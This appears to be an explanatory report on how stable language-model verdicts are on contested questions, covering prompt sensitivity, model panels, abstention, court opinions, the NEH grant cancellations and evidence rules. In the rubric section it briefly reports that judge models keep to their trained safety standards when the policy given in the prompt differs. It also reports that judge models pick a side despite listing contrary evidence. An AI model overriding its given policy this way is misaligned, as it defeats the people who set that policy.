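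The rule for ties can then matter more than the temperature. When Feng and colleagues counted a tie as no verdict, lowering Qwen's temperature appeared to reduce accuracy by 1.9 points. When they broke ties with a coin toss, lowering the temperature appeared to raise accuracy by 8.0 points. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but the gap between them is larger than chance would explain. A tie is useful information in a contested case because it means the content wasn't strong enough to outweigh the order. A coin toss discards that information and brings back the randomness that the extra runs were meant to remove.

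### Pools of wordings

The user can pool wordings by asking the question in several equivalent ways and combining the verdicts. This directly addresses sensitivity to wording, which voting over repeats of a single prompt conceals.

Subasic and colleagues tested averaging over five wordings on three datasets with human ratings. The correlation between the model's scores and people's was 0.42 to 0.49 with the original wording and 0.54 to 0.55 with the average. They report a higher correlation, 0.55 to 0.63, when a score is accepted only if more than half of the wordings produce it. But this rule drops the cases with no majority score, which are probably harder and made up 41% of cases on tasks with more than two options. When the researchers kept those cases and used the average for them, the correlation was 0.51 to 0.61, not clearly better than averaging every case.

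They also did not compare five wordings with five sampled runs of one wording, so some of the gain may come from asking the model more times.

Running five wordings takes five times as much computation as running one. Subasic and colleagues reduced this to about twice as much by training a small classifier to predict which judgments needed the extra wordings, and still recovered 86% of the decisions made with all five. On their yes/no tasks, the original wording gave the same answer as the majority of the five in 94.7% of cases, so they suggest using only the original wording for such tasks. That advice suits routine grading better than contested questions, where the other 5% of cases are likely to be concentrated.

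Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, reports a larger gain in stability. GPT-4o mini sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, using 20 prompt wordings at temperature zero. Labels from single wordings agreed on about 71% of questions, while majority votes over ten wordings agreed on about 95%. Part of that increase probably comes from overlap, because two sets of ten drawn from the same 20 wordings share five on average.

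Pools with no wordings in common agree much less. Suppose that 60% of all acceptable wordings lead to "yes". A random pool of five would have a "yes" majority 68% of the time, and two officials with separate pools would get different verdicts 43% of the time, compared with 48% if each used a single wording. Larger pools would converge on the verdict that most acceptable wordings produce, which is a better target than the verdict from one arbitrary wording. But someone still has to decide which wordings are acceptable. In the invented audit of the rural nursing grant, three wordings favoured "yes" and two favoured "no", so swapping a single wording could reverse the pool's verdict.

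Pooling answers across wordings can't correct an error that all the wordings share. When Liu asked the models to rate political claims on a six-step scale of truthfulness, they chose the exact correct label only about 30% of the time, with little difference between wordings. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency" and warns that voting can reinforce it.

### Definitions and rubrics

A written definition can make verdicts steadier by changing the question. If the prompt defines landscaping as "any lasting change to the ground or structures of a garden", the trampoline job clearly qualifies, and the margin might rise from 0.4 to 4, too far from zero for a change of wording or order to flip the verdict. If the prompt instead defines it as "planting and caring for vegetation", the margin might be −4, and the verdict would be an equally stable "no".

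In both cases, whoever wrote the definition made the real decision. People disagreed about whether landscaping covers built structures, the writer settled that point, and the model only applied the definition. This is often the right approach, provided the writer has the authority to settle the point and does so openly. An agency that defines "relates to DEI" before it reads any grants has made a policy that others can examine. If it leaves the term undefined, as American officials did when they asked ChatGPT about humanities grants, the model's answers depend on its training and accidents of wording. An official who drafts the definition after seeing which grants it would exclude is close to prompt shopping.

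Sometimes a model writes the definition. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, score news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies against rubrics (written lists of criteria). Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria on which the models disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. On the summaries, agreement among the models (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Rewriting an equal number of other criteria made little difference, so the gain came from clarifying the disputed ones. On the medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that Han and Kim had set in advance.

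Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting may have led all the models to apply a reading that the experts didn't hold. A model that clarifies an ambiguous criterion without human scores has no information about which reading the experts used. Han and Kim therefore recommend using disagreement between models to find the ambiguous criteria, and using people's labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria mean. Nakamura and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote their own coding rules.

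A definition steadies the verdict only if the model follows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing a rubric's criterion while keeping the conversation and reply the same. The judge's verdict should also have reversed, but it did for only 16.8% of one model's replies and 32.2% of another's. Some of these failures may come from trouble with negatives. Han and Kim saw Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explain that a reply failed a negatively phrased criterion, then mark the criterion as met. *TenetBench* (2026), a test of models against professional codes of ethics, cites another cause: judges tend to keep to the safety standards they learned in training when the policy in the prompt differs.

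Long rubrics add another source of variation. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a model's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria are in the same prompt. Only a third of the samples received the same verdicts when the researchers varied the set of criteria. Asking about each criterion separately avoids this but takes more runs.

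A user can check whether a definition has any effect by replacing it with a contrary one and seeing whether the verdicts on clear cases change to match it.

### Panels of different models

Models tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies, so a majority vote among them helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated. With unrelated errors, a majority vote of nine models that are each right about 68% of the time would be right far more often than any one of them.

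Kohli (2026) measured this effect in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their majority. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the formula that Zhang and Martinez use for repeated answers, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models like them could never raise this above about 2.6.

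Kohli calculated that a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have matched the human majority on about 94% of pairs. The actual panel of nine models matched it on 72.0%, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. That comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because nobody can identify the best model without the human answers. The weakest of the nine scored 64.4%, so a panel protects a user from choosing a weak model.

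Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that the nine models have in common, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and an answer might be one that 45 people in 100 also give. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Choosing models from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between those from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score of three models never beat the most accurate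 single judge and fell short of it by up to 12.8 points.

A panel of models is more useful for finding doubtful cases than for deciding them. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, but when they split, the panel's majority matched it only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it would be if the models erred independently. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous cases, while the panel was wrong in 9.1%.

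### Longer reasoning

Letting a model reason at length uses more tokens and can make its verdicts more accurate but less repeatable. Feng and colleagues gave Gemma4-31B up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before it chose between two answers. On 32 items, the chance that two identical runs disagreed rose from 1.3% to 9.3%, while the votes came closer to the correct answers on average. A test on 80 new items confirmed the rise in disagreement. A user who adds reasoning may therefore also need to add voting.

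When the nine models in Kohli's panel reasoned step by step, the correlation between their errors rose to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Reasoning also doesn't reliably remove the effect of presentation on contested questions, since the models that reasoned more about split court appeals were often more sensitive to the order of the parties.

### Abstaining and referring the case to a person

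All the remedies so far try to produce a verdict. The alternative is to withhold the verdict when the runs disagree and let a person decide. The runs need to use different wordings and orders, because repeats of a single prompt will hardly ever disagree at temperature zero.

Giving the model permission to abstain is not enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that could declare the evidence mixed but often picked a side anyway. In one test, each judge listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When a judge wrongly picked a side, it had usually listed evidence against its own verdict, although two open-weight judges had done so in fewer than half of such cases. An external rule that counts votes doesn't depend on the model to identify a close call.

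Abstention reduces errors but also discards correct verdicts. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compared a single judge with a more elaborate system that could abstain. The system withheld a verdict on 132 of 300 claims, and the single judge had been right on 63 of them. When the system did give a verdict, it was correct 78% of the time, only slightly better than the judge's 75% when it ruled a claim true or false.

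Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what a referral costs. Feng and colleagues count a wrong verdict as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of c:

average loss = P(wrong) + c × P(abstain)

With Qwen's temperature lowered and ties treated as abstentions, wrong verdicts fell by 12.8 percentage points and abstentions rose by 14.7. If a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of c, the average loss changed by −0.128 + 0.147c, which is an improvement if c is below 0.87. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, the improvement is well supported only if c is below about one sixth.

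On contested questions, the number of referrals can be very large. If Kohli's panel had issued only unanimous verdicts, people would have had to decide 681 of the 1,000 pairs. Ordinary work contains more easy cases than that sample did, so the share referred to people would usually be lower.

The person should decide before seeing the model's verdict. *TenetBench* hid verdicts from its annotators to avoid a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people who see a model's verdict simply ratify it. A single person's answer is also only one draw, since people change their minds about borderline cases too. Sending the case to several people who decide separately costs more, but it can show whether people disagree about the question as the model's runs do.

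## How such verdicts have entered court opinions and government decisions

Judges and officials have asked chatbots contested questions, usually without the checks described so far. In three American court opinions, the chatbot's answers did not decide the case, but officials at a federal agency used ChatGPT's answers to help choose which grants to cancel.

### Judge Newsom's two questions about landscaping

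Newsom's clerk asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" before asking about trampolines. ChatGPT defined it as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and its examples included paths and fences as well as plants. Newsom understood the word the same way. He didn't want to trust the definition just because he agreed with it, so he went on to the trampoline question and then put both questions to Bard. The appendix to his concurrence prints one reply from each chatbot to each question. Neither question mentioned the drain, the retaining walls or the insurance policy.

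Newsom proposed that judges use chatbots alongside dictionaries and other aids, and never apply an answer mechanically. His main argument was that models learn from a large amount of everyday writing. He also pointed out that a query costs little or nothing, while few courts could survey the public, and that judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another.

In retrospect, he thought the general question was the right one to ask, because models are better at describing usage than at applying a word to particular facts. He admitted that he had given little thought to his wording, and he advised others to try several prompts and models and report the range of answers.

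A judge who asks a model only for a definition avoids an unstable verdict but must still decide whether the definition covers the case, which is the contested step. ChatGPT and Bard gave similar definitions of landscaping, but when asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping, ChatGPT answered yes and Bard answered that it depends.

### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

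Newsom followed part of his own advice a few months later, in *United States of America v. Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024). Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, taken the money and left, all within about a minute. Nothing in the record indicated that he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a harsher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Earlier decisions had applied this to any robber who leaves the victim no alternative but to comply, so the court had to apply it to Deleon. Newsom accepted that those decisions were binding but thought they were wrong.

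He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude for its ordinary meaning. When he asked Claude again, the second reply was shorter and gave fewer examples, which unsettled him. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, each time in a new chat. A clerk also ran the question once with the temperature at zero.

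The 30 replies differed in length, layout and examples, but Newsom found that they all described physical restraint as involving tangible force, through either bodily contact or an object. That matched the reading he and Judge Rosenbaum favoured, under which pointing a gun is not enough.

Newsom gave two reasons not to worry about the differences between replies. The first, that chatbots vary their wording by design, is correct. The second was that people stopped on the street would also define the phrase in slightly different words, so the variation reflects ordinary speech. This argument is weaker because the amount of variation depends on the temperature setting, which he could not change in the free chatbots. A lower temperature would make the replies nearly identical, even though people's usage would vary as much as before.

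Small differences between definitions can also matter in the next case. One of Claude's replies listed blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint, but none of ChatGPT's ten did. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether robbers physically restrain people by using guns to keep them where they are, and in some of those cases a robber also blocked the way out. The reply at temperature zero contrasted physical measures with verbal commands and psychological tactics, the distinction closest to Deleon's case, but none of ChatGPT's ten ordinary replies did.

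Newsom did not ask the models whether Deleon had physically restrained the cashier, so his experiment produced no verdicts that could vary. He also used only one wording, so he did not test prompt sensitivity.

### Judge Deahl's question about a hot car

*Generative Misinterpretation*, a 2026 law review article by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein that criticises these uses of chatbots, describes a similar episode in the District of Columbia Court of Appeals. Nina Ross had left her dog in a car for over an hour on a hot day. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the majority overturned her conviction for animal cruelty because the evidence did not prove that this would harm the dog. The majority relied on an older case where the court reversed a conviction for leaving a dog outside in the cold.

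Judge Joshua Deahl argued in dissent that the danger of hot cars is common knowledge, while the danger of cold weather is less clear-cut. He and his clerks asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes, with the windows down a few inches, when it is 98°F (37°C) outside. ChatGPT answered with an unequivocal yes. They also asked about leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C), and the answers amounted to "it depends".

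Deahl said ChatGPT is definitely not a good proxy for common knowledge. He still counted its agreement as a point in favour of something being common knowledge, and its failure to agree as a stronger point against.

However, only the cold-weather prompt names a breed, and a German shepherd's thick coat is a good reason to answer "it depends". Asking about the same dog in both prompts would have made the comparison fairer.

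### The case for asking models about contracts

Newsom drew on Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation*, which makes a detailed case for using language models in contract disputes. They argued that courts are short of money and that existing methods of interpretation are expensive and uncertain. A model can read an entire contract along with other evidence, which suits judges who care about context. It is also cheap and fairly predictable, which suits judges who keep to the text. They wanted judges to use models as tools but make the decisions themselves. They warned against taking the models' probabilities literally and said the techniques still needed validation.

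Arbel and Hoffman turned models' outputs into numbers in several ways. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote that it was 90% confident that most policyholders would expect their insurance to cover a burglary. In another, three chatbots each rated 100 times, on a 100-point scale, whether a loan agreement could reasonably allow early repayment, and the ratings averaged about 41. For a third contract, Arbel and Hoffman wrote 20 versions of a yes/no question and counted the yes answers. They also read the probabilities of individual words directly.

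Grimmelmann and colleagues object that these numbers measure different things. The "90%" is text that the model generated the same way it generates any other word. The share of yeses across 20 wordings measures how often the model gives that verdict when the question is reworded. A court would have to decide which number to use, and *Generative Interpretation* does not settle which one it should be.

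### A prenuptial agreement under another model

Grimmelmann and colleagues reran two of Arbel and Hoffman's examples and Newsom's questions about landscaping. They call Arbel and Hoffman the most careful proponents, so faults in Arbel and Hoffman's results would be a reason to distrust less careful work.

One example came from *Famiglio v. Famiglio*, a Florida divorce case. Under the couple's prenuptial agreement, the length of the marriage ran from the wedding to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing date applied. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and asked which filing counted. Where its reply had to name the filing, the model gave "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%.

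OpenAI has since retired davinci-003. When Grimmelmann and colleagues gave the same prompt to the replacement that OpenAI recommended, "first" was more than twice as probable as "second". The original probabilities imply a margin of about 4.9 in favour of "second", which is too large for rounding or most random draws to reverse the verdict. Changing the model moved the margin by more than 5.6 and did reverse it.

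The probabilities also depended on how GPT-3.5 phrased its answer. "First" was twice as probable as "second" when the opening words led to "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as probable as "first" when they led to "the date of the ___ filing". The software selects the opening words partly at random, so the probability of one word in one sentence does not show how often the model would reach each verdict.

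Arbel and Hoffman had suggested restricting the model to a one-word answer. Grimmelmann and colleagues tried this by making the question multiple-choice, with these results for four of the models:

| Model | "First" is A, "second" is B | "Second" is A, "first" is B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | A (first), 91% | A (second), 91% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | A (first), 96% | A (second), 94% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | A (first), 100% | A (second), 59% |
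| Claude 3 Opus | B (second), 90% | A (second), 100% |

The first three models favoured option A whichever filing it stood for. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable Claude model in the table, chose the second filing both times, as did an early version of GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o seemed less sensitive to the order, but they often declined to choose. The names in the question affected how often they declined. GPT-4 Turbo committed immediately to the second filing 18.3% of the time when Jennie was filing and Mark was paying, and 49.0% of the time when the names were swapped.

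### The trampoline question again

Grimmelmann and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-3.5 Newsom's two questions. This time it answered that installing an in-ground trampoline does not usually count as landscaping.

They traced the change to the first reply, in which the model defines landscaping. That definition stays in the conversation and affects the verdict, much as written reasoning does. They measured how details of the definition changed the ratio of yeses to noes in the second reply:

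| Detail of the definition | Change in the ratio of yes to no |
|---|---|
| List of examples ends with "or other elements" instead of "or other features" | +71.4% |
| List contains two man-made features, such as fences and paths | +40.3% |
| List begins with "such as" instead of "including" or "for example" | +32.6% |
| Definition uses the phrase "ordinary meaning" | −29.8% |

Newsom happened to get a definition that favoured a yes in nearly every detail. It used "such as", ended its list with "and other elements", named paths and fences, and did not use the phrase "ordinary meaning". No single detail settles the answer, though. If yes and no began equally likely, a 71.4% rise in the ratio of yes to no would increase the chance of a yes from 50% to 63%.

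A larger test ran two wordings 1,000 times each on a version of GPT-3.5. One used Newsom's questions, and the other put them as someone might type them in a hurry, beginning "whats landscaping mean?"

| Wording | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Casual | 6.6% | 42.4% | 51.0% |

With this many runs, chance can't explain the difference. If "maybe" answers are left out, the share of "yes" answers drops from 61% to 13%. The difference is better evidence of prompt sensitivity than the single reversed reply, which could have been an unusual draw.

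The most common answer under both wordings was "maybe", so a plain yes or no misrepresents this model's answers. Lee and Egbert, by contrast, counted 68 yeses in 100 replies to Newsom's trampoline question. They may have used a different version of ChatGPT, or counted "can be considered landscaping" as a yes where Grimmelmann and colleagues counted it as a maybe.

### How settings changed the meaning of "flood"

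The last rerun involved no prompt. After Hurricane Katrina, policyholders and insurers disputed whether "flood" in an insurance policy included flooding with a human cause, such as the failure of a canal wall. Arbel and Hoffman studied this with vectors, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text. Phrases with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions.

Arbel and Hoffman used ten models to measure how close the insurance clause was to phrases describing natural and man-made causes of floods, with unrelated phrases such as "tears of joy" as a check. The natural and man-made causes were mixed together in the results. They took this as support for the view that a flood can have a human cause.

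The measure they used, cosine similarity, depends on the point from which one compares the directions:

similarity = ((a − r) · (b − r)) / (|a − r| × |b − r|)

Here a and b are the vectors of two phrases and r is the reference point. Two vectors can look close together from one reference point and far apart from another, as two stars can when seen from different places. Arbel and Hoffman used the default reference point. Grimmelmann and colleagues also tried the insurance clause as the reference point.

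The second choice was how to put the ten models on one scale. Arbel and Hoffman's code set the nearest phrase to 0 and the furthest to 1 for each model, so one unusual phrase can shift the scores of all the others. If three phrases are at distances of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, the middle one scores 0.17. If the furthest were at 0.20 instead, the middle one would score 0.50, even though its distance is the same. Grimmelmann and colleagues tried a simpler way of rescaling.

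| Reference point | Original rescaling | Simpler rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Natural and man-made causes mixed together | Inconclusive |
| Insurance clause | Fails the check with unrelated phrases | Natural and man-made causes mostly separate |

Running the code took a few hours and about $50. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that Arbel and Hoffman never mentioned their choice of settings in the article, although a reader could find it in the code. They do not call the original settings unreasonable. A judge who saw only the finished chart would not know that other reasonable settings gave the opposite result.

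### What the proponents can answer

Arbel and Hoffman had anticipated some of these problems. They recommended checking one model against another and tried 20 wordings for one of their contracts. They suggested that more sophisticated models tend to converge on the same meaning. Newsom also recommended using several prompts and models.

Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that such fixes can hide the problem. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with each other in the multiple-choice test, but only because both preferred option A. Requiring a one-word answer removes variation in how the model phrases its reply, but it gives no reason to think the remaining phrasing is right. They argue that nobody has yet established a reliable method, though they don't claim that one is impossible.

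A better defence is that the reruns used older models, from 2024 or earlier, and even within that group Claude 3 Opus was more consistent than Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust in the later insurance study, and Arbel and Hoffman also found steady answers in their recent work on missing contract terms. But the order of the parties still affected large commercial models' verdicts on split appeals, and Choi's paraphrases and the nine forms of the insurance question show that the Famiglio and trampoline results were not isolated.

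When a court reviews a verdict from a retired AI model, a newer, better model's answer would not show whether that verdict was typical of the retired model's answers.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and public history, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes this as the largest mass termination of grants since the agency's creation in 1965. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had reviewed the grants for links to subjects such as DEI.

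One of them, named Fox, decided on his own to use ChatGPT. He gave it short descriptions of the grants with a prompt, which the technology news site Techdirt prints in full. The prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and specified a reply of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and then giving a brief explanation. A former DOGE employee testified that he did not define "DEI" in the prompts and did not know how ChatGPT understood it, according to the Miami Herald (2026). ChatGPT's answers went into a spreadsheet alongside recommendations from the agency's staff.

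Several features of the prompt made a yes more likely or a doubtful case harder to see. The phrase "at all" set a very low threshold, which a project might meet by mentioning women or a minority. The prompt required a "Yes" or "No", which ruled out "it depends". Because the verdict came first, the explanation could not affect it. The short descriptions left out most of what the applicants had written.

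ChatGPT reportedly flagged more than 1,000 of about 1,160 grants, or at least 86%, including one for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour. The agency terminated 97% of grants, but that figure does not measure how often ChatGPT flagged them. The agency cancelled at least 240 more grants than the roughly 1,160 in the ChatGPT count, so ChatGPT's answers cannot account for every cancellation.

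Fox set a low threshold by writing "at all" in the prompt, and ChatGPT applied it to every description. Such a prompt could return the same answer for most grants every time, so the high share of yeses does not show that the verdicts were unstable. The prompt would still be a poor way to find grants whose main purpose was DEI. Asking whether each project was "mainly about DEI" would probably have flagged far fewer.

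On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, she found that they violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection and contradicted Congress's purpose in creating the agency. SDNY Blog, which covers her New York federal court, reports that she also found that the government had exceeded its legal powers and that DOGE officials had decisive authority over which grants to cancel. These grounds would apply even if ChatGPT had returned the same answers on every run.

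Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* recounts that the government had suggested the classifications were ChatGPT's, but Judge McMahon attributed them to the government. AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for May 8, 2026* (2026) quotes her as calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and reports that DOGE's use of AI did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the grant cancellations and ordered it to withdraw the termination letters, but did not require it to pay the grants immediately.

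### One prompt, written by the person who wanted the answer

Newsom, Deahl and Fox each relied on a single wording of the question. Newsom's 30 queries in *Deleon* repeated one wording across three models. Among these uses, only Arbel and Hoffman varied the wording, testing 20 versions of a contract question.

None of this is evidence of prompt shopping, but a reader who sees one prompt and one reply cannot tell whether they came from a first attempt or a tenth. A lawyer who wants a chatbot to say that installing a trampoline is landscaping could run the same prompt ten times and show the court only one transcript with a "yes". With the casual wording that Grimmelmann and colleagues tested, 6.6% of runs returned "yes", so ten runs would produce at least one about half the time. With Newsom's wording, 12.4% did, which raises the chance to 73%.

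Someone who asks again when an answer looks odd, and stops when it looks right, will tend to end up with the answer they expected, even without meaning to. Newsom was aware of this danger, but Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that he took comfort when the replies matched his own impression, and they ask what he would have done if the replies had differed.

Newsom answers that lawyers and judges can already shop for dictionary definitions, and that nobody abandons dictionaries for that reason. He thinks chatbots are probably harder to manipulate if the user discloses every query and reply. Disclosure helps if it includes the discarded attempts, because an opponent can then try other wordings. But a user has far more prompts to choose from than dictionaries. Waldon and colleagues warn that a user can steer a model towards a preferred answer even with a method that appears rigorous and neutral.

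Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who favours using AI to decide cases, has suggested that AI could decide veterans' claims for benefits. Officials worried that it was too stingy could adjust the prompts until a satisfactory share of veterans received benefits. If the officials published the target and used the same final prompt for everyone, this would be closer to setting a policy than to prompt shopping. But two prompts could produce the same approval rate while favouring different veterans, so meeting the target would not show that the right claims had been approved.

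## How stable a verdict should be before it bears on a decision

Researchers who have proposed standards for using models in legal decisions ask for stable answers and a reason to think those answers are relevant. American evidence law and the European Union's AI Act bear on the question, but neither sets a level of stability. How stable a verdict should be depends on what people do with it.

### Robustness, soundness and the two gaps

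Purushothama and colleagues set two conditions for using a model to find the ordinary meaning of a word. The model must be robust, meaning that harmless changes to the question don't change its verdicts, and sound, meaning that its verdicts approximate those of ordinary readers. They consider both conditions necessary but not sufficient, because a model that met them might still have other serious faults. They set no threshold for robustness. On soundness, they argue that using a model that gets the majority view wrong in one case in six, as GPT-4 did at its best, defeats the purpose of consulting one.

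Grimmelmann and colleagues call a similar pair of problems the reliability gap and the epistemic gap. A method has a reliability gap if small changes to the prompt or the software reverse its results. They compare this to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who improvises the questions. A method has an epistemic gap if nobody has shown that it measures what its users think it measures. A survey asking cereal buyers for the temperature of the sun would have an epistemic gap however many people took part, because their beliefs are poor evidence of it.

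The epistemic gap can remain even when a model is sound. If a model matched public opinion on 95% of grants, it would be a sound guide to how the public uses the phrase "relates to DEI", but an official would still need a reason to let public usage decide who gets funding.

A method doesn't have to give the same result under every variation. Grimmelmann and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin from two inches above a table instead of two feet. If experiments show that low tosses are less fair, researchers can exclude them. Similarly, a user could leave out "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" because people find double negatives hard too. The reason for excluding a wording must apply whatever verdict that wording produced.

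Closing the epistemic gap requires an outside standard. Engel and McAdams compared ChatGPT's answers with survey results, and three of their four ways of querying the model gave answers that differed significantly from the survey. Unikowsky found that Claude reached the same result as the US Supreme Court in 27 of 37 cases. In the other ten, he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that he was then no longer treating the Court as the standard, so the number of matches could not establish that Claude was right.

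Trademark law is their example of a field that has closed both gaps. Legally, whether "Fish-Fri" means one company's coating mix or any mix for frying fish depends on how consumers understand the name, so asking them measures the right thing. To make the answers reliable, experts developed standard practices for choosing respondents, ordering questions, adding control questions and analysing the results. Lawyers still attack the wording of each other's surveys, and judges treat a survey as one piece of evidence among several. One study found that presenting a survey or evidence of actual confusion only slightly improved the odds of winning.

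If courts treated chatbots the way they treat trademark surveys, each side in a dispute like Snell's would hire an expert to specify the models, prompts, variations and statistical tests. Each side could then ask why the other's prompt said "plaintiff" instead of using a name. The comparison is less helpful for the DEI grants, because trademark law makes consumers the authority on what a mark means, but nobody has that authority over what "relates to DEI" means. An agency that copied every survey practice might therefore still not know what its results measured.

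### Rule 702 and the unfinished Rule 707

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party calling an expert witness in an American federal court must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. An expert who relied on a model's verdict would have to defend it on those terms. The rule does not mention stability, but a lawyer could argue that a method is unreliable if its result depends on whether the question says "relates to" or "concerns".

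Furman (2026), chair of the committee that drafts the evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers a model's output without an expert, for example through a witness who only ran the model. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

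The proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such output. After public comment, the committee redrafted it so that the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it. The accompanying draft note comes closer to requiring stability. Judges would usually consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances and whether the output "can be reproduced or audited". The note also suggests that an opponent might discredit the output by showing prior inconsistencies. An opponent who reran the trampoline prompt and got a "no" could presumably use that answer.

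The draft would still miss much of the problem. Fixing the seed makes a verdict reproducible even if it is unusual. The note also accepts validation studies that show a low error rate, but an error rate can't be calculated for contested questions because they have no agreed right answers.

Bellin would instead treat a model's statements as hearsay and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Furman's committee considers the rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is true of ordinary cross-examination, but as long as the model is still available, a lawyer can ask it the question again in different words, which is rarely possible with an absent witness.

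No version of Rule 707 is in force. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment. The committee then heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Some critics feared that the rule would cover surveillance footage and location data, and others feared that only wealthy parties could afford the necessary experts. The Department of Justice thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence.

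In May 2026 the committee held back its redraft for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

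Both rules apply only to evidence that parties offer in court, so neither would have affected Newsom's queries or the DOGE officials' review. Grimmelmann and colleagues observe that a judge who consults a model has in effect recruited an expert whom neither side can challenge.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the systems themselves. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a numerical level, but an explanatory passage, the European Commission's *Recital 74*, ties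 the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

This arguably covers prompt sensitivity, because two officials who phrase a question differently are people interacting with the system, and a changed verdict is an inconsistency. But "as resilient as possible" doesn't specify how much inconsistency is acceptable, and a system with a high declared accuracy can still be quite inconsistent. If a model is right about 90% of clear yes/no cases under each of two wordings but makes its mistakes on entirely different cases, its verdicts will flip in 20% of cases.

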